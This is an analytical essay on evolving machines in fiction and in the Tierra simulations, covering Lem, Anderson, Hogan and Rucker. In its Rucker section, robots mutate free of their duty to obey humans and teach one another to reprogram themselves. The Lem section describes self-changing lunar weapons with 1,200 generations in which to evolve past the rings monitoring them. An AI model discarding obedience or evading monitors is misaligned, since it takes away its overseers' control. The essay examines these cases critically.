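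The argument from cost also has a gap. If circuits are as cheap as corn, an army saves almost nothing by using stupid soldiers. Small size must be what keeps Lem's soldiers simple, since an ant-sized machine has little room for circuits and little energy to run them. The claim that military competition favors low intelligence therefore depends on his reasons for making the soldiers small.

### Why the soldiers shrink

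Lem bases his main argument for small weapons on the extinction of the dinosaurs. About 65 million years ago an asteroid or comet struck the Earth, and the dust blocked sunlight for months. The large reptiles died out, but by Lem's figures at least 700,000 of some 750,000 insect species survived. He concludes that the more destructive a force is, the smaller a system must be to survive it, so an army that expects nuclear attack should consist of very small soldiers.

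The comparison is looser than Lem makes it sound. The dinosaurs, as Lem himself explains, starved when the plants died, but machines do not eat plants. Dispersal is a stronger reason for making weapons small. A bomb that destroys everything within two kilometers can wipe out a tank force gathered in one valley, but it would destroy only about one soldier in eight hundred in a swarm spread evenly over 10,000 square kilometers. Lem compares this to firing nuclear weapons at a cloud, which soon fills the holes. The bomb also costs far more than the soldiers it destroys.

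Lem's new soldiers are "synsects", or synthetic insects. Some burrow into the ground before a nuclear attack and crawl out afterward, while others fly and are plane, pilot and missile in one. Against older weapons they work like germs, getting into engines and gun barrels, corroding the metal and blowing up the fuel.

Some of Lem's miniature weapons advance in swarms like locusts, with all their instructions built in, so they need no contact with headquarters. Others approach in scattered pieces and assemble themselves into a larger machine at the target. His simplest example of this second kind is a cloud of uranium or plutonium particles, too thin to detect, that comes together to form an atomic bomb.

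That bomb would probably fizzle. The material in a nuclear weapon has to come together in a tiny fraction of a second, or stray neutrons start the chain reaction early and the heat drives the pieces apart. Lem (1987) mentions another weakness in *Peace on Earth*, a novel whose hero reads a similar history. An enemy who breaks into the cloud's communications can make it gather before it reaches its target.

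In *Peace on Earth (1987)* (2022), a review of the novel for Robohub, the roboticist Robin Murphy objects that Lem skips over the limits of power and communication. Wind is a further problem on Earth. A mosquito flies at about half a meter per second, so an army of mosquito-sized machines would need more than two days to cover 100 kilometers in still air, and a light breeze could carry it the wrong way.

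### What runs upside down

Lem's weapons start large and become microscopic, and their brains shrink from a human's to an ant's. His imaginary experts call this an upside-down evolution because in nature microscopic forms came before larger ones.

| Change | What does the selecting | Who supplies the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks and planes lose their crews | Prices, and the shortage of willing soldiers | Human engineers |
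| Weapons shrink to the size of insects | Nuclear bombs and guided missiles | Human engineers, borrowing from insects |
| Swarms disguise themselves and learn to recognize their own side | The enemy's defenses | Human engineers, later machines |
| Attacks imitate natural disasters | The danger of being identified | Lem does not say |

The description "smaller and less intelligent" fits the single soldier better than the army. Lem says that each army is far more complex than a beehive and resembles an ecosystem, with rival and cooperating kinds of machine. Large organisms also evolved from combinations of small cells, so an army that assembles itself from tiny parts develops in the same order. Intelligence remains in the computers, which replace the generals because they are better at strategy, and the simple soldiers carry out plans that no human can follow.

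Human engineers design the first microarmies. Later, machines design new soldiers, test them in combat and send the designs that pass to mass production. This is directed redesign in which success in battle affects what gets built, whereas nothing in Dick's "Second Variety" shows that it does. Lem's soldiers leave no offspring, so the replicator is the design, as it was for cars in *Summa Technologiae*. On Regis III, by contrast, the small machines outlasted the large ones without anyone designing new models.

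Officers who lose their jobs join a terrorist underground, and the authorities crush it with tiny police machines that hide in cracks in the rebels' wallpaper. The machines are modeled on the cockroach, which has fine hairs that detect the slightest movement of air. Politicians keep their titles after they have lost their power. Each party comes to rely on a computer for advice, and by the time its leaders notice that the computer is doing their thinking, they have already become its mouthpiece.

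### Attacks that look like weather

A weapon lasts longer if the enemy does not recognize it. Planes used to identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, but Lem's weapon makers use methods copied from immune systems instead. They also copy natural camouflage, so a weapon may look like pollen, a gnat or a drop of water. Eventually the attack itself looks natural. Rain dissolves roofs and power lines, cattle die of an unknown disease, a hurricane changes course, and nobody can tell whether an enemy is responsible.

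Such attacks help the attacker because the victim doesn't know whom to punish. Investigators can't question an artificial microbe as they could a human saboteur. Governments also fake disasters on their own territory, making them look just artificial enough for the public to blame a foreign power. A reviewer quoted on Lem.pl sums up the result as a world where people cannot tell friend from foe or war from peace.

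Even with better detectors, a country could make more false accusations than true ones. Suppose it suffers 200 natural disasters and ten disguised attacks in a year, and its experts judge each kind correctly nine times in ten. They will identify nine of the attacks but also blame an enemy for twenty natural disasters. More than two-thirds of their accusations will be false, and a government that retaliates each time will start wars over natural disasters.

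Negotiation fails for a similar reason. If one side offers to give up a weapon, the other assumes that the first side has a newer one. Talks also take longer than inventions, and Lem compares the diplomats to people who agree to ban Greek fire just as someone invents gunpowder. Kirkus Reviews called the essay frightening and plausible. The essay's picture of disguised war is the more plausible part, because such a war requires only some weapons that can't be traced to their sender, not a whole army of insects.

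### An arms race on the Moon

In *Peace on Earth*, the powers escape from this situation by moving their weapons to the Moon. The novel's hero, the astronaut Ijon Tichy, explains how the Geneva Agreement works:

1. Each country programs its own "planet machines", which are something between a factory and a robot.
2. The Lunar Agency, a United Nations body, takes them to that country's sector of the Moon. They run on sunlight, build with local materials, and can change themselves and multiply.
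3. Everyone then leaves, and nobody may go back to look, not even the Agency.
4. A government that wants its weapons returned must apply to the Agency. Its rivals will find out and apply for theirs.

No government knows what its own sector has produced or how it compares with the others, so none can count on winning a war. Lem calls this the doctrine of ignorance. The Kirkus review of *Peace on Earth* describes the intended result as a self-adjusting stalemate. Tichy thinks the scheme is absurd, since an unknown arsenal is useless in politics. The scheme is also fragile, because ignorance deters only a cautious government, and an optimistic one could assume that its weapons were the best.

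The selection is as badly aimed as it was on Dneprov's island, because the rules keep the sectors apart and a weapon can compete only with others from its own sector, whatever the enemy's weapons are like. Some generals also worry that weapons adapted to the Moon will not work on Earth. The monitoring is another weak point. Two rings of devices surround the Moon, the outer one watching the inner, and both are to stay unchanged for a hundred years while the weapons keep evolving. At one generation a month, the weapons would have 1,200 generations in which to evolve a way past them.

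After a while people begin to fear a "lunar cancer", in which the weapons join forces and attack the Earth. The machines would gain nothing by attacking, but Tichy points out that evolution also produces cancer, which does animals no good. The comparison is apt, because a tumor grows when cells that divide faster leave more copies, even though they eventually kill the body that feeds them. The Agency puts the odds of an attack at one in two hundred million, and nobody believes it. When all the probes it sends to inspect the sectors disappear, the Agency sends Tichy, who is supposed to stay in orbit and operate a remote-controlled body on the surface.

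### What Tichy brings home

Tichy lands in person after his equipment fails, and wanders into a field that cuts the connection between the halves of his brain. The field is a weapon meant to make a whole army collapse. He comes home with little memory of what he saw, and agents of several powers chase him for whatever the silent half of his brain may know.

By then the sectors are no longer separate, and their machines have fought one another. According to TV Tropes' *Peace on Earth*, a page written by fans, weapons designed to kill people have become less common because the Moon has no people to kill. Some remain, including the device that injured Tichy, but natural selection on the Moon would mainly favor whatever disabled other machines.

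That would explain the ending. The guards had watched for weapons crossing a border, but Tichy, who was sent to inspect the weapons, unknowingly carries home some lunar dust, the product of a long necroevolution. It ruins the Earth's computers and the information stored in them, but living things survive, as they would not in a gray goo disaster. The dust evolved where all its competitors were machines, and the Earth's machines have never had to defend themselves. It needs no plan to invade, so Tichy could be right in his vague impression that nobody on the Moon was plotting against the Earth.

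Culture.pl links the ending to Lem's earlier novels *The Invincible*, whose cloud wipes memories from brains, and *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub*, in which a microbe destroys the world's paper. In this ending, the more a society relies on computers, the more it loses.

### Lem's later views

Lem was more cautious when he wrote about real miniature technology. In *A Challenging New World* (Lem, 2001), he reports that scientists had made the basic switches of a computer from single molecules, and he expects a new kind of computer within about five years. That was too soon, as silicon chips are still standard in 2026. He also notes that etching chips becomes more expensive as they get smaller, whereas his earlier essay depended on falling costs. He hopes that chemical assembly will make them cheap, much as his imaginary bacteria had.

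The same article describes a natural weapon simpler than any wasp. A phage, a virus that attacks bacteria, drifts in a fluid until traces of waste lead it to a bacterium. It then takes over the cell and makes it produce hundreds of new phages. Lem applies this to medicine, imagining tiny vehicles that deliver drugs to a particular organ, and does not mention weapons. He compares people who expect to master such things quickly to a savage who has discovered the catapult and thinks he is close to space travel.

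Lem returned to war in a 2004 essay for Russia in Global Affairs. He now wrote that the Moon was too far away to matter much militarily. But he kept the argument about cost, observing that a single hacker could paralyze American industry, while one launch of an antimissile missile would cost 100 million dollars. As in the novel, the more computerized a country is, the more it has to lose. He had less confidence in mindless soldiers, though. He argued that terrorism had reduced the value of America's technological lead because machines could not predict what a human attacker would do.

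Small drones have since supported Lem's argument about cost much better than his argument about intelligence. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones hidden in trucks, and destroyed bombers worth far more than the drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones took part, with as many human operators.

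## Damaged plans and abandoned factories: "Epilogue" and Code of the Lifemaker

In Poul Anderson's "Epilogue" and James P. Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker*, the owners want machines that will do the same useful job forever. The owners die, the plans that the machines copy get damaged, and the errors give rise to metal plants, animals and people. Nobody intends these changes, whereas in Rudy Rucker's robot novels of the same period a designer makes his robots mutate on purpose, and in *Peace on Earth* governments put their weapons on the Moon so that the weapons will change while nobody is watching.

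### The rafts that stopped coming ashore

In Anderson's "Epilogue" (*Analog*, March 1962; reprinted in the collection *Explorations*), a hundred people leave Earth just before a world war. An engine fault throws their ship three billion years into the future. They return to a planet without oxygen, where metal shafts fifty feet tall hold black plates up to the sun. Three of them land, and a four-armed robot carries them off to its cave. There the biologist Hugh Darkington and the engineer Frederika Ruys work out what must have happened.

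The characters in "Epilogue" suspect that the machines evolved from the sea rafts of their own time. Each raft was a floating box with a motor, solar batteries and a small metal works. It extracted minerals such as magnesium or uranium from sea water, delivered them to a depot on shore and went back for more. It also carried an electronic template, a full record of its design, which controlled the machinery that made its spare parts and complete new rafts. The first raft cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the fleet then grew at no further cost.

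Darkington guesses that the war left too few people to rebuild, and that radioactivity then destroyed one species after another over the following centuries. The rafts went on delivering minerals to empty docks. Radiation also damaged their templates, so they began to build faulty copies, most of which sank. A few faults were useful. Some rafts, for instance, stopped going ashore and so avoided the decades that others spent waiting for someone to unload them.

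That fault would spread quickly. Suppose a raft builds one copy for every two years it spends at sea, fills its hold in two years and then waits twenty years at the dock. It makes one copy every 22 years. A raft that never goes ashore makes eleven in that time, and those copies are multiplying too. While people were still emptying the holds, the wait was short, and the owners would presumably have scrapped a raft that brought them nothing. Once the people were gone, natural selection favored the rafts that no longer delivered their cargo.

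Later a raft appeared that could take metal from other rafts. Anderson calls these other rafts a richer source than the ocean, which understates the difference. A ton of sea water contains only about a fifth of a milligram of copper, so a raft would have to filter about five million tons to get one kilogram, while another raft contains copper already drawn into wire.

Over hundreds of millions of years the machines moved onto the land and formed food chains. Stationary types fill the role of plants, dissolving ores with strong acids, making alloys and storing sunlight in tiny cells. "Sawyers" cut slabs from them, and hunters eat the sawyers. Some stationary machines broadcast signals that take control of small animals and make them walk into a grinder. Parts are still largely interchangeable, as the original engineers intended, so a hunter can either digest a victim's organs or install them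 in itself. When one of the humans blows off half of the robot Zero's arm, Zero's mate replaces it with the arm of their unfinished child.

Zero and his kind make crossbows, criticize one another's poetry by radio and pray. Anderson explains their intelligence only briefly, through Ruys, who suggests that they evolved as hunters from the start, as if people had descended from tigers. *How Robotic Evolution Began* (2014), a blog post on the story, adds that natural selection would favor machines more sensitive to their surroundings, and argues that enough sensitivity becomes consciousness. Better senses would help a hunter, but the post does not explain how sensing turns into awareness.

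The radiation is less convincing as an explanation. Magnetic recordings withstand it rather well, and Darkington thinks the radioactivity lasted a few centuries at most. It could have started the process, but most of the variation over the next three billion years must have come from something else, such as wear or ordinary copying errors.

### How Hogan's factory loses its plans

*Code of the Lifemaker* (1983) describes its mechanism in much more detail. In the novel's prologue, which Baen Books has put online, an alien ship almost a mile long searches for planets rich in metal. On each one its robots build a factory, which makes more robots and then a second factory, and so on until the whole surface is producing goods for the aliens. About 1.1 million years ago, a supernova floods the ship with radiation and scrambles many of its programs. Another supernova in the same cluster destroys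 the aliens. The ship drifts for a hundred thousand years, then lands on Saturn's moon Titan. Titan has little accessible metal, but the programs that should reject such a place no longer work.

The robots build Factory One, and the reproductive system then develops through a series of faults:

1. The factory requests the plans for making robots. A wrong connection sends each plan straight through the factory to the robots of that type, and the ship's originals erase themselves.
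2. A robot's memory is too small for a whole plan, so each robot of a type that Hogan calls "Freds" ends up with a different portion.
3. To make more Freds, the factory's control program, the Supervisor, collects portions from many of them and fits them together. The instruction to save the result is missing, so the factory deletes the plan after every batch.
4. The Supervisor can learn to reduce waste. It discovers that some Freds hold about half the plan, and begins to use matching pairs of them and ignore the rest.
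5. The programs for starting up a new Fred are also missing, so the Supervisor copies everything it finds in the chosen pair, including the instructions for making Freds. Each new Fred leaves the factory with half a plan and can become a parent itself.

The copying often drops or repeats passages, and Freds start to take odd shapes. Many fail their tests, and the factory breaks them up for parts. Some work but carry too little of the plan to become parents. A few inherit a program from the ship that requests more of their type and raises the urgency of the request until the factory builds them. These soon fill the production list. They are in effect the first parasites, since they multiply by using up the factory's capacity and leave none for the goods it was meant to produce.

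Step 4 is directed redesign, because the Supervisor adopts matching pairs to save time, but everything afterward depends on the lack of a master plan. If the Supervisor had stored one complete plan, it would have built every Fred from that plan, and an error in one Fred would not have passed to later ones. Dneprov's crabs can evolve because they also have no master plan.

### From scavengers to sexes

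Metal is scarce on Titan, so the factories compete. One prospers in a meteorite crater where the impact exposed metal-bearing rock, and another freezes to a halt on a barren ice field. Factory Thirty-two can collect raw materials but not process them, so it sends them to Factory Forty-seven, which makes parts for Thirty-two's scavengers.

The aliens had supplied scavenging robots that collected wrecks for recycling. Some of these lose the ability to tell wrecks from working machines and start to take live robots apart. Their victims die out unless they happen to fight or run away. Factory Fifty's own offspring destroy it by dismantling it at one end and delivering the pieces to the other. The most successful factories have defenders that attack any robot from elsewhere.

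Competition between factories also limits the greedy robots. A factory that builds only the most insistent types will run short of miners and scavengers, and one with a better mix will outlast it and set up more factories. Lem's swarms on Regis III needed a similar limit to keep shirkers from taking over.

Sexual reproduction begins because Factory Seventy-three has no radio. Its robots have to return and plug themselves in to deliver their half-plans. They can forage beyond radio range, which gives them an advantage, but when one delivers its half, the Supervisor must store it until a robot with the matching half arrives. A busy Supervisor often deletes the half before then. Some mutant robots then transfer their halves to any compatible machine, usually another robot of their own type. The receiver makes space by trimming its own programs, which makes it clumsier for a while, and takes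 a complete plan to the factory.

A robot in this condition is more likely to reach the factory if its partner stays to protect it, so natural selection favors partners who stay, receivers who choose them, and courtship displays that influence the choice. The prologue ends there, before anything intelligent exists. According to the publisher's description in Arc Manor's *Code of the Lifemaker*, by the time humans arrive, Titan has intelligent robots called Taloids, who grow their houses and worship a maker of machines. The prologue describes two pressures that might lead toward intelligence, the value of quick decisions far from the factory and the need to judge a mate, but much more would have to evolve in the million years between.

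| | Von Neumann's machine | "Epilogue" | *Code of the Lifemaker* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the plan | A tape in each machine | A template in each raft | Half a plan in each robot |
| Where changes come from | Accidental changes to the tape | Radiation damage to the template | Damaged software, then faulty copying |
| What builds the offspring | The machine itself | The raft itself | A factory that many robots share |
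| What does the selecting | Nothing, while parts are unlimited | Supply of metal, predators | Factory tests, the production list, supply of metal, predators |

Anderson's template works almost exactly like von Neumann's tape, but Anderson adds the scarcity that von Neumann left out. Hogan also uses the plan both as instructions and as something to copy, but divides it between two parents. Vitanyi (1973) had argued in *Sexually Reproducing Cellular Automata* that a sexual version of von Neumann's machine would need two tapes. Hogan's robots have only one plan, split in half, so they have no second copy to make up for a damaged passage.

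### Why most changes break a machine

The details of an engineered plan have to agree. If an error moves a bolt hole by a centimeter, the bolt no longer fits, and a second error is unlikely to move the bolt to match. Programs have the same problem. The biologist Thomas Ray calls ordinary machine code "brittle" in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). Hardly any possible programs work, so a random change to a working one will almost certainly ruin it.

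How serious this is depends on the number of errors in each copy. Suppose errors occur independently and 99 in a hundred are fatal.

| Average errors per copy | Copies that work | Copies that work and differ from the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 in 270 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1 in 209,000 |

Only copies in the last column can be improvements, and they are most common at about one error per copy. Hogan's plans are "seldom identical", which suggests a rate higher than one. At five errors per copy, a factory would have to build about 140 robots to get one that worked. This might be sustainable, because the factory tests new robots before they leave and reuses the parts of those that fail. Anderson's rafts have no such safeguard, and lose the metal whenever a faulty copy sinks.

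Hogan's redundancy protects against damage less than it seems to. At first many Freds carry the same passages, so a Supervisor could compare them and override a damaged copy, but it never does. Once it relies on matching pairs, it reads only one copy of each half. Repetition within a plan is more useful, because one copy of a section can keep doing the old job while the other changes. Living things have acquired many of their genes this way.

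Recombination can repair plans. If one line of Freds has a fault in the first half of its plan and another has a fault in the second half, crossing them can produce offspring with neither fault. Recombination can also combine two improvements that arose separately, but it does little for improvements that are useless on their own, such as Lem's electric heart and magnetic blood. If two lines have become too different, halves of their plans may no longer fit together. Hogan allows for this, since most offspring of exchanges between tribes end up as scrap.

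Because there are many factories, one disaster does not stop them all. But they all inherit Factory One's damaged software, and errors in a factory's own programs are much more dangerous than errors in a robot's. A faulty Fred delays the factory, while a faulty Supervisor can stop production altogether. Hogan says the factories' software remains unstable as they multiply, but he does not explain why enough Supervisors keep working.

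The long timescale of "Epilogue" is a better answer to the objection. In a comment on *Machine Evolution* (2024), another blog post about the story, a reader suggests that Anderson chose three billion years because helpful mutations are so rare. If a million rafts each build a copy every ten years, they will make ten trillion copies in a hundred million years. Even if only one copy in a billion is an improvement, and chance eliminates four in five of those, two thousand will spread. But if rafts sink faster than working copies replace them, more time only makes extinction more likely.

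Both writers also begin with changes that random damage could easily cause. A raft stops returning from sea, a scavenger loses the check that kept it from attacking live robots, and Factory Seventy-three loses its radio. An error is far more likely to remove something than to add a working part. Grinders, courtship and poetry are much harder to explain as losses.

### What happened in Tierra

By the time Hogan wrote, people had been trying to evolve self-copying things in computers for thirty years. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, describes how Nils Aall Barricelli filled a row of memory cells with numbers in 1953, at night on a computer in Princeton. Each number's value set how many places along the row it copied itself, and a collision between two copies could produce a different number. Nothing more complicated appeared until Barricelli made each number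 depend on others to reproduce. Groups of numbers then multiplied together, acquired parasites and swapped pieces. The swapping began early in every experiment, which makes Hogan's exchange of half-plans look less fanciful.

Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, is closer to the novels because its replicators are working programs. He started with one program of 80 instructions, which only copied itself, in a memory with room for 60,000. The copies soon filled most of the memory, and the system then deleted programs to make space, starting with those that were old or made many errors. It also flipped a bit in about one of every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, between one in thirty and one in twelve copies contained an error, so most of them worked.

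Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions Tierra executed, and a single flipped bit could produce one. Each program finds its own end by searching for a marker. The flipped bit makes the start of the copying routine look like that marker, so the program measures itself as 45 instructions long and leaves the routine out of its offspring. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run one another's code, so it can use the copying routine of a complete program nearby. Because it has less to copy, it multiplies faster.

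Some of the longer programs became immune to the parasites, and some parasites evolved a way around the immunity. Other programs then evolved that took over a parasite's processor when it tried to use their copying routine, and made it copy them instead. The parasites died out, and the survivors became so similar that some could reproduce only in groups, which cheats then invaded. The parasites had also made copying errors that moved pieces of code from one program to another. Ray found that this shuffling could keep evolution going even without flipped bits.

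Tierra is good evidence for the middle of Hogan's story. Once replicators can use one another's machinery, a small loss can turn one into a parasite, and selection then favors victims that can resist it. Tierra is much weaker evidence for the beginning of the story, because Ray designed its programming language so that programs could survive random changes. The language has only 32 instructions, each five bits long, so every flipped bit produces another valid instruction. Tierra's programs also jump to the nearest matching pattern, whereas ordinary programs jump to a numbered location, which may be wrong after a single insertion.

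Ray designed Tierra this way because he thought ordinary machine code might not support much evolution. Hogan's aliens had no reason to design their software like this, since they wanted their factories to stay the same. Tierra's programs also never had to find metal or build a body. Ray compared them to the self-copying molecules of early life, and wrote that their evolution still fell far short of the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period.

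## Robots made to mutate on purpose: Rudy Rucker's Software and Wetware

Hogan's factories evolve because radiation damaged their software. In *Software* (1982), by the American mathematician Rudy Rucker, a scientist deliberately makes robots mutate because he believes people cannot produce a mind equal to their own any other way. *The Ware Tetralogy* (Rucker, 2010) reprints the novel with its sequel *Wetware* (1988) and two later books.

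### Ten months to build an heir

The scientist, Cobb Anderson, starts with thousands of simple programs in a bank of computers. He tests them, erases the weaker ones, makes random changes to the survivors and lets some of them merge in pairs. In 1995, after fifteen years of this, thirteen self-reproducing robots go free on the Moon. By about 2020, when the story takes place, their descendants, the boppers, have built a city called Disky. Three arrangements keep them evolving:

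1. Once a month every bopper must plug into a machine called the One. Many boppers revere it, but it is only a cosmic-ray counter that flips ones and zeros in their programs according to its recent clicks.
2. Every tenth visit wipes the bopper's mind. It therefore has ten months to build a "scion", a new body that carries a copy of its program.
3. Parts are scarce. Boppers use computer chips as money, and constant inflation weeds out those that earn too little.

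These arrangements meet Lewontin's conditions. The One supplies variation, scions inherit their parents' programs, and some boppers leave more scions than others. Two factory workers die in the street without leaving any. A bopper called Cindy-Lou has parts for two scions and invites the famous Ralph Numbers to "conjugate" with her by linking their processors. The inheritance is also Lamarckian, since a scion receives everything its parent has learned.

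The monthly scrambling would destroy ordinary software. Suppose each visit makes one change on average and, as in the example of Hogan's robots, 99 changes in a hundred are fatal. Only one bopper in 20,000 would survive ten visits. For nine in ten to survive, no more than about one change in a hundred could be fatal, so Anderson's programs must tolerate damage extremely well. A repair robot tapes Ralph's memories before a dangerous trip and restores him after his circuits melt. Boppers could avoid mutating in the same way, by making a tape before visiting the One and loading it afterward, but Rucker gives no reason why they don't.

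### From Gödel's theorem to evolution

In a museum under Disky, a hologram of the logician Kurt Gödel recites a passage that Anderson puzzled over throughout the 1970s. Rucker discusses the same passage in *Infinity and the Mind* (Rucker, 1982), under the heading "Towards Robot Consciousness". In the novel, a paper about Anderson's idea has the same title. In *Can Robots See God?*, Rucker recalls hoping in the 1970s to prove that no computer program could fully emulate a human mind, a belief he now calls a will-o'-the-wisp.

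Rucker also knew Gödel, and *Memories of Kurt Gödel* (Rucker, 1982) describes visiting him at the Institute for Advanced Study. Rucker asked whether a single Mind lay behind everything in the world, and Gödel said yes, adding that it was not confined to people's brains. These talks contributed to Rucker's view that consciousness is simply existence, so robots and rocks both have it. The case for evolving minds rests instead on the museum passage, where Gödel says that people cannot turn all their mathematical intuitions into a program, but that a machine equal to those intuitions might exist, and that people might even discover it.

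Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. Such a system works like a machine that prints theorems forever. Suppose it prints only true statements, and consider the sentence "This machine will never print this sentence." Printing it would make it false, so the machine never prints it, and the sentence is true. Gödel found a way to turn such sentences into statements about whole numbers. He showed that any system with a finite description, no contradictions and enough power for basic arithmetic leaves some question about whole numbers undecided. In his second theorem, he showed that no such system can prove that it is free of contradictions.

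Rucker gets from there to evolution in five steps:

1. Human mathematical intuition never leads to a contradiction, because, as Gödel believed, it perceives mathematical objects that really exist.
2. Suppose somebody writes a program that captures all of this intuition, and recognizes it as such. That person then knows that the program is free of contradictions.
3. The program cannot prove this about itself. The person therefore knows something that the program cannot prove, so it did not capture everything after all.
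4. A program equal to human intuition could still exist. But if it cannot prove itself free of contradictions, people cannot prove it either. Rucker concludes that they could never understand the program well enough to see that it matched their own minds, presumably because it would be too long and subtle.
5. Evolution can produce things that nobody understands. People could therefore set up conditions in which such a program arises, even though they could not design it.

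### Where the argument holds

The first step is doubtful because mathematicians make mistakes, and sometimes their basic assumptions are wrong. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that the axioms Frege had taken for laws of logic led to a contradiction. If human intuition contains contradictions too, the theorem puts no limit on a program that copies it.

Step four claims too much. The theorem prevents people from proving that the program is free of contradictions, but they might still be able to read it or write it. Rucker's own book supplies a counterexample when it notes that the axioms and rules behind all of classical mathematics fit into a few printed pages. Students can understand every line, yet the system, if it is free of contradictions, cannot prove that it is. A programmer might, by luck, write a program equal to human intuition and never know it. The argument only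 rules out writing such a program and knowing for certain that it matches one's own mind.

Rucker later made this point more briefly. In the preface to the 2005 edition, he withdraws his earlier claim that nobody could even name the program of a humanlike machine, and offers a "mind recipe". It starts with a million random programs, tests them on books, films and games, replaces the weaker ones with mutations and combinations of the better ones, and continues for a billion generations. Because the recipe is short and completely definite, it in a sense names the final program, although nobody could follow how that program works.

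The recipe does not need true chance, and Rucker suggests producing the "random" changes with a simple formula that multiplies the last number by 214,013 and adds 2,531,011. *Infinity and the Mind* had already shown that random choices do not free a machine from Gödel's theorem. The cosmic rays in the novel are therefore a convenient source of variation, with no special power to create minds. Mr. Frostee, a large bopper hidden in an ice-cream truck, disagrees and tells Anderson that the cosmos lovingly directs the boppers' growth through the One. If he is right, useful changes should turn up more often than chance would explain, but no character tests this.

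Running the recipe with a million programs over a billion generations requires a million billion tests. At one second each, they would take a single computer about 32 million years, or a million computers about 32 years. Anderson's robots have time for only thirty generations, at ten months each over twenty-five years, although Ralph counts thirty-six. Most of the evolution must therefore have taken place in the laboratory.

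Rucker uses the theorem against John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who had argued from it that no machine can equal the human mind. He prefers the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1960 reply that watching a machine behave sensibly does not prove it will never contradict itself. Rucker compares this to sharing an office for fifteen years with someone who one day goes insane. People work together even though they cannot prove that their colleagues are consistent either.

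In the museum, Anderson's recorded voice says, "We cannot build an intelligent robot." Gödel's theorem does not support so broad a claim. It applies only to machines that match all of human mathematical intuition, and a robot could mine ore, run a business or lead a revolt without that. Evolution is also only one way to get a mind that nobody designed. The boppers slice up Anderson's brain and copy his mind into a machine, much as Moravec later forecast. Evolution does not have to lead toward mathematics, either. Anderson could write laboratory tests that rewarded mathematical ability, but on the Moon the robots that get hold of chips win. Rucker says only that some of them might take an interest in mathematics.

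### Losing the duty to obey

The first robots on the Moon have three priorities, taken from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. They must protect humans, obey humans and protect themselves, in that order. In 2001, after an unusually long session with the One, Ralph finds that he can refuse to follow these priorities. He then shows the other boppers how to reprogram themselves.

The freedom to disobey thus begins as a mutation and then spreads through directed redesign, because Ralph can teach it to other robots without waiting for anyone to reproduce. Natural selection would probably have favored it too, but much more slowly. Suppose obedient robots send a tenth of their output to Earth and a disobedient one keeps everything. The disobedient robot then has 11% more to spend on scions. If one robot in a thousand starts out disobedient, its line needs 66 generations, or 55 years, to reach half the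 population.

Anderson tells Ralph that he expected some bopper to break free within a few years, and that he did not want to "father a race of slaves". At his trial for treason, his side argued that nobody could prove he was responsible for what a random process produced. The prosecutor reasonably replied that Anderson had made one instruction unalterable, the order to keep visiting the One. He could have tried to protect the duty to obey in the same way.

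The instruction to visit the One needs protection because most mutations do harm, so a bopper that skipped its visits would usually do better than one that went. Natural selection would tend to remove the source of the boppers' variation. In *Infinity and the Mind*, Rucker considers shielding the robots' life-support programs instead, but worries that this would block later progress. He points out that lungs are bad for a fish but very good for an amphibian. He does not explain how the instruction survives once the boppers can rewrite their own programs and build their own hardware.

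A cattle breeder also works with variation he did not design, but he chooses which animals breed, and he would have culled Ralph. Anderson resembles a breeder when he writes tests in the laboratory. On the Moon he sets the mutation rate and the ten-month deadline, and leaves the rest to the struggle for parts. Dneprov's Cookling did much the same and expected a better weapon. Anderson does not mind which robots win, but the army, which had built a control center for its lunar war machines, did.

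### Big boppers and little boppers

By 2020 ten or fifteen boppers have grown enormous. They include a hotel, a museum and a spaceship, and each controls mindless bodies called remotes. GAX, a chip factory as large as a city block, has locked out its workers. It no longer needs them because one skilled worker let GAX absorb his program, and his old body is now a remote.

GAX tells the other boppers to join it or go without work. A bopper without work cannot buy the chips it needs to build a scion before its next wipe, so if it refuses, its line may end within ten months. If it accepts, its program survives inside GAX but has no scions of its own, because it is copied only when GAX copies itself, much as a cell in an animal's body depends on the animal to reproduce.

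Ralph admires the big boppers as the next step in evolution, although he also believes that struggle alone has driven boppers forward. These views conflict, because a few giants that absorbed everyone would leave little variation for natural selection to work on. Mr. Frostee wants to go further and join all humans and boppers into a single mind. That mind would have no competitors, so it could improve only by redesigning itself.

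Merging does not end conflict between individuals, either. The spaceship runs a copy of a young woman named Misty, who keeps telling a passenger things the ship wants kept secret. Mr. Frostee explains that big boppers have to put up with this because a human personality with parts removed is only "a boring bundle of reflexes". When Anderson's copy refuses to kill a friend, Mr. Frostee has to shut him out of the robot body they share.

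The One gives the little boppers their best chance, because it wipes large machines as well as small ones. While GAX's mind moves into its scion, its remotes can only follow stored instructions, and a crowd breaks in. If a thousand small boppers had staggered deadlines, only three or four would be changing bodies on any one day, whereas GAX has to risk everything at once. Lem's small machines outlast large ones because they need less energy, but the little boppers' advantage comes from how they hand over to their successors. That advantage is not quite enough, since GAX recovers and kills most of the attackers with magnets before a human visitor blows it up. The little boppers go on to win the war, and Disky returns to anarchy.

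### Writing robots into DNA

*Wetware* opens in 2030, eight years after humans retook the Moon and drove the boppers underground. The boppers already control some people remotely, and now they "decide to start building people", in the words of Rucker's web page for the series. According to a summary on the book site Margins, they put their own software code into DNA and produce a new form of life.

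*Infinity and the Mind* hints at this idea. Rucker imagines a robot mathematician printing out its program in a very compact code, and compares the result to a sperm cell. He puts the capacity of a human brain at about ten billion computer words, which at 32 bits a word and two bits per DNA letter makes 160 billion letters, about fifty times as many as a sperm carries. The DNA could hold a plan from which a mind develops, but probably not everything a parent had learned, all of which a scion built from chips receives.

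In return, the boppers would no longer depend on chips. A living body builds itself from food, and its cells copy the added code along with everything else without interpreting it, as von Neumann's copier duplicates a tape. Even if humans destroyed every chip factory on the Moon, the code would keep spreading as long as its carriers had children.

Cells copy DNA very accurately, but not perfectly. At the usual human rate, a plan of 100 million letters would pick up about one new error each generation. Natural selection would remove errors that left their carriers with fewer children, but not errors that damaged only the robot part of the mind, unless that part helped its carriers reproduce.

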